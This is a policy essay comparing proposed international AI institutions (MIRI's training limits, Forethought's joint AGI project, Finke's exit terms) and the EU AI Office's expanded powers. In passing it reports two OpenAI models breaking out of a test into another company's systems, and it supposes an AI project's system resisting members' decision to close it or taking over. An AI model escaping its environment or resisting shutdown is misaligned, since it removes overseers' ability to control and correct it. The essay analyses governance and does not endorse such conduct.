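In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a body that would verify limits on AI training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all intellectual tasks until doing so is safe. Developers train a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some existing models already exceed, and inspectors would have to approve smaller runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some research.

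In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research group Forethought proposes a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project and would need its permission to train very large models outside it. Forethought calls the plan work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The plan borrows its structure from Intelsat, where votes depended on investment. The other common model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Forethought does not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better of the two.

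In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concentrates on how an agreement should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, and recommends that they create a new organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limit.

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Verify limits on training and research | Build AGI and license other large training runs | Propose conditions for relaxing a limit |
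| Voting | Consensus of the United States and China | By share, with 52 percent for the United States | Agreement of all parties, or of a chosen group |
| Amendment | Consensus of the same two | Two thirds of the votes | Not specified |
| Exit | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | No clause | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |
| Expiry | None | Permanent rules due five years after AGI, or in 2045 if sooner | After five years, with a possible two-year extension |

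The proposal for a standards body has the most political support and the least detail. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, national leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. They did not mention voting, amendment, exit or expiry. Twenty-six countries had backed the call by 25 September, but the United States and China had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). In November, governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*), but the pledge does not set up an institution.

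Small clauses in these drafts determine who would be in control. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Under the European treaties, by contrast, a ruling by the Court of Justice stands if governments disagree about it. Once both countries in MIRI's draft had approved a stricter limit, however, either could stop their council from relaxing it.

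In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, enough to take ordinary decisions alone and block any major one. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, so all nine together would have just over the two thirds needed to amend the treaty. But companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares, and those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, more than two thirds, and could amend the treaty by itself. Forethought's summary of the plan prevents this by requiring two thirds of the founders to agree as well, but the draft treaty omits that rule.

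### The AI Office and the digital omnibus

The European Union already has a body that supervises AI companies, the AI Office, which the Commission created by a decision of January 2024. The AI Act, adopted later that year, made it responsible for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Office is legally part of the Commission, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies. It can also make a company withdraw a model, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. All these powers rest on ordinary legislation, which the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council can change together.

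The EU amended its AI Act before much of it had taken effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The Parliament adopted it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Without it, companies would have had to start complying six days later with the main rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

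The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most high-risk rules will apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that fewer products count as high-risk, and removed overlapping requirements for machinery. But they added a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

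The same law gave the AI Office more powers. Under the original act, the Office supervised applications built on a general-purpose model if one company had made both. It now has exclusive responsibility for these applications, and for those where two companies in the same group made the model and the application. It can inspect remotely or on site. National authorities keep responsibility for some sectors that have their own supervisors, so AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, describes the Office's powers as delimited.

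The governments and the Parliament revised the law within about eight months, relaxing companies' obligations and giving the Office more to do. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which argues that the AI Act demands too much of companies, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels mostly gained time. An intergovernmentalist would say that governments strengthened the Office because they wanted to. Pierson would point out that the Commission wrote the proposal. The Office is part of the Commission, and governments can amend the act only if the Commission proposes it.

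The case cannot yet settle that argument, because nobody has seriously tried to take away the Office's main powers. Its early critics have mostly wanted it to do more. In July, after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the Union had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reports. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported how few people the Office had to evaluate models. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

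### A hurried founding

Both Forethought and MIRI expect governments to act suddenly. Forethought wants a good design ready in case an event changes political opinion and leaders move quickly, and Scher and colleagues want measures prepared for when leaders are ready to act. Pierson's account implies that governments acting in haste could lose control of the result, though neither group says so. Forethought wrote its draft treaty without a summit deadline and still left out a rule that limits American control. Negotiators rushing to respond to an AI disaster could easily leave out more.

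Pierson's argument about short time horizons applies better to a joint project than to a limit on training. He describes leaders who accept an early benefit and leave the loss of authority to their successors. A joint project offers that bargain, because members would share costs and get access to advanced chips long before the project became powerful. A limit on training costs chip makers and AI companies money immediately, while its benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened anyway. A leader who thinks only of the next election would probably refuse it. If governments sign such a limit, it will more likely be because they fear a near-term danger.

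### A charter for a technology that keeps changing

A charter that limits training by counting calculations would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers would need only 1/243 as many after five years. To keep blocking models of the same ability, the institution would have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ calculations to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the draft's current threshold for requiring approval.

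This is why the draft bans research that would make training more efficient and lets technical staff change the limits. But the ban could grow too. Scher and colleagues say it may eventually have to cover other approaches to AI if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. The breadth is understandable, since researchers could get around a narrow definition by inventing a method it does not cover. But it also gives later officials more room to put the rules to new uses, as the Court of Justice did with "safety" at work.

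The body could also come to regulate more people without anyone deciding that it should. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement to use a monitored facility would mostly affect companies and universities. If the price of computing power halved every two years, the same amount would cost about $16,000 after ten years, and a rule meant for data centres would apply to small firms and some hobbyists. Mahoney and Thelen would call this drift. Governments could correct it by raising the threshold, but under MIRI's draft either the United States or China could refuse.

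A treaty drafter therefore has to choose between fixed limits that stop working and flexible ones that give officials a lot of discretion. Neither choice keeps the institution doing exactly what its founders intended.

### New governments and new dependants

Like Pierson, Finke expects governments' preferences to change. He thinks their views of the risks and benefits of AI will change faster than their views on most other subjects, and that they will want a way out for that reason. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that President Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax". The change could therefore be large, since a president with that opinion could inherit a treaty from a predecessor who thought AI might kill everyone.

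Under MIRI's draft, that president could withdraw the country after a year's notice but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use sabotage or military force if they had credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence. The lack of an exit clause in Forethought's draft may bind a new government more than it appears to. Under the general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

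Over time, some people would also come to depend on the institution. Finke warns that somebody might spend money to keep the limits in place even after AI development had become safe. He does not say who, but one candidate is a company that already owns one of the best models, because the MIRI draft would let it keep selling that model and prevent competitors from training a better one. The operators of monitored facilities would have similar reasons to defend the rules.

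A joint project would probably create much more dependence. Its members would have agreed to stop training the most advanced models outside it, so after several years a country that left might have no developers, data centres or recent experience of its own. The nearest parallel is a country in the euro that no longer has a currency to go back to. Investors would also expect their share of the profits. A standards body would be easier to do without, although Britain's decision to keep accepting the European safety mark suggests that firms would resist having to meet a second set of standards.

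Limits on training would also create opponents, including chip makers, AI companies and researchers who could no longer work on what they know best. These opponents are rich and well organised, so such an agreement might undermine itself, as Jacobs and Weaver think some policies do. None of the drafters estimates whether supporters or opponents would be stronger after ten years.

### Who could take a power back

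MIRI's draft gives the United States and China firm control over the technical staff. Either can veto a staff decision, and together they can dismiss the director-general. Other governments would have much less control. They could recommend amendments but not vote on them, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the two countries agreed. Inspectors from both countries would have to be physically present to approve larger training runs in, say, France or India. A smaller government would lose control to two other governments rather than to an independent agent, much as borrowers from the International Monetary Fund do.

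Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow. Adding members would give more countries a say, but it would also give each new member a veto. By Tsebelis and Garrett's reasoning, more vetoes would make it harder for the staff to get new powers approved, but also harder for governments to withdraw powers they had already approved.

An AI institution with one task could therefore gain powers, as the nuclear inspectors did after governments discovered Iraq's secret programme. Those powers would not automatically be permanent, but they would be hard to remove if they bound every member, continued unless governments agreed to end them, and had at least one supporter with a veto. As dependence grew, fewer governments would want to remove them. None of the writers on AI puts it this way. The argument is inferred from institutions that had no advanced AI of their own and regulated technologies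 that changed more slowly.

### The great powers might not care

Someone who doubts that treaties matter could argue that the worry about losing control is misplaced, because the United States and China would ignore an AI institution or leave as soon as it became inconvenient. Neither has supported the leaders' call. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that the monitoring system could detect a secret violation but could not stop an open one. Other countries would have to stop it themselves. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

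This objection is convincing when applied to the great powers. Nothing in the history of international organisations suggests that such a body could hold the United States to a limit on AI that its government had firmly decided to break. MIRI's exit clause requires a departing country to surrender chips, but this would work only if that country cooperated or the others were willing to use force.

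The great powers' ability to leave makes the problem worse for everyone else. A middle-sized country might give up its large chip clusters, accept foreign inspectors and then find that one of the two countries that wrote the rules had stopped following them. It would have lost several years of development and gained little safety. The more easily great powers can leave, the more reason smaller countries have to ask for a vote, an expiry date or a right to suspend their own obligations if a great power leaves.

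### An institution that owns advanced AI

The opposite worry is that no charter could control a body that had very advanced AI. Finke thinks a global development project could become powerful compared with any one of its member states, and that governments might hesitate to create it for this reason.

Pierson's theory does not cover an institution that can resist a unanimous decision by its members to close it. The Commission, the Court and every other agent in the historical cases needed governments for money, enforcement or both. If all EU members agreed tomorrow to abolish the Commission, it could not stop them. An AI project that could do most economically useful work might pay for itself, and its staff, or the AI system itself, might be able to resist such a decision, in which case the voting rule would not matter much.

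Whether this could happen depends on how AI develops. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists several scenarios that might follow the first AGI. In one, bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. A joint project would then remain about as dependent on governments as Intelsat was. In another scenario, an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests takes over. The history of delegation gives no way to judge which is more likely, so the long record of weak international organisations is no reassurance about this one.

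A verification body would be less dangerous because it would not develop AI, although under MIRI's draft it could demand copies of models that others had trained. Its influence would come mainly from what it knew about the world's chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use centralised chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They reply that a race to superintelligence could put even more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a reason to prefer their agreement to no agreement, but not to one with less intrusive monitoring or better protection for smaller countries.

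### What a charter could do, and what it would cost

The simplest protection is an expiry date, since governments that disliked what the institution had become could let it lapse. Finke recommends one after five years but warns that AI companies expecting the limits to end could spend the last years preparing for a burst of development, and that lobbyists could focus on the renewal date. Governments might need stricter limits to compensate. This is a problem of credible commitment, because a country will not give up an advantage in AI if it thinks its rivals are only waiting for the agreement to end.

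How much notice a member should give before leaving depends on whether outsiders or departing members seem the greater danger. Finke fears that a country outside the agreement could suddenly catch up. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so he allows members to leave on four months' notice. Scher and colleagues are more worried about the member that leaves, so they want a year's notice, during which inspectors can remove its chips.

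Forethought and MIRI also suggest physical controls. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the model. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. MIRI mentions switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, which would make it harder for either to leave. But if any one founder could use a shutdown switch, a dissatisfied founder could stop the whole project, much as the United States stopped appeals at the World Trade Organization by blocking appointments.

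New powers could also apply only to states that accept them, as the nuclear inspectors' broader access does, but the countries that most need inspection could refuse.

A charter may work better if it treats the limits on AI separately from the institution's powers. Countries need confidence that the limits will last, but they do not need the same confidence that officials will keep every power they acquire while enforcing them. The charter could keep the basic limit in force until all members agreed to relax it, while any extension of the staff's authority would expire after two years unless members renewed it. MIRI's thirty-day rule for emergency changes already does something like this, although an extension that the council approves has no end date. The European legislators who passed the omnibus did the reverse by postponing many of the law's obligations and enlarging the Office that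 enforces it.

The separation cannot be complete. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit on training is nine times weaker after two years unless somebody tightens it, so a government could escape the limit by refusing to renew the staff's power to adjust it. Likewise, if inspectors lost access to data centres, the ban would still be in the treaty, but no country would have much reason to believe that the others were obeying it. Governments would have to decide in advance which powers the limit could not survive without, and accept that those powers will be hard to take back.
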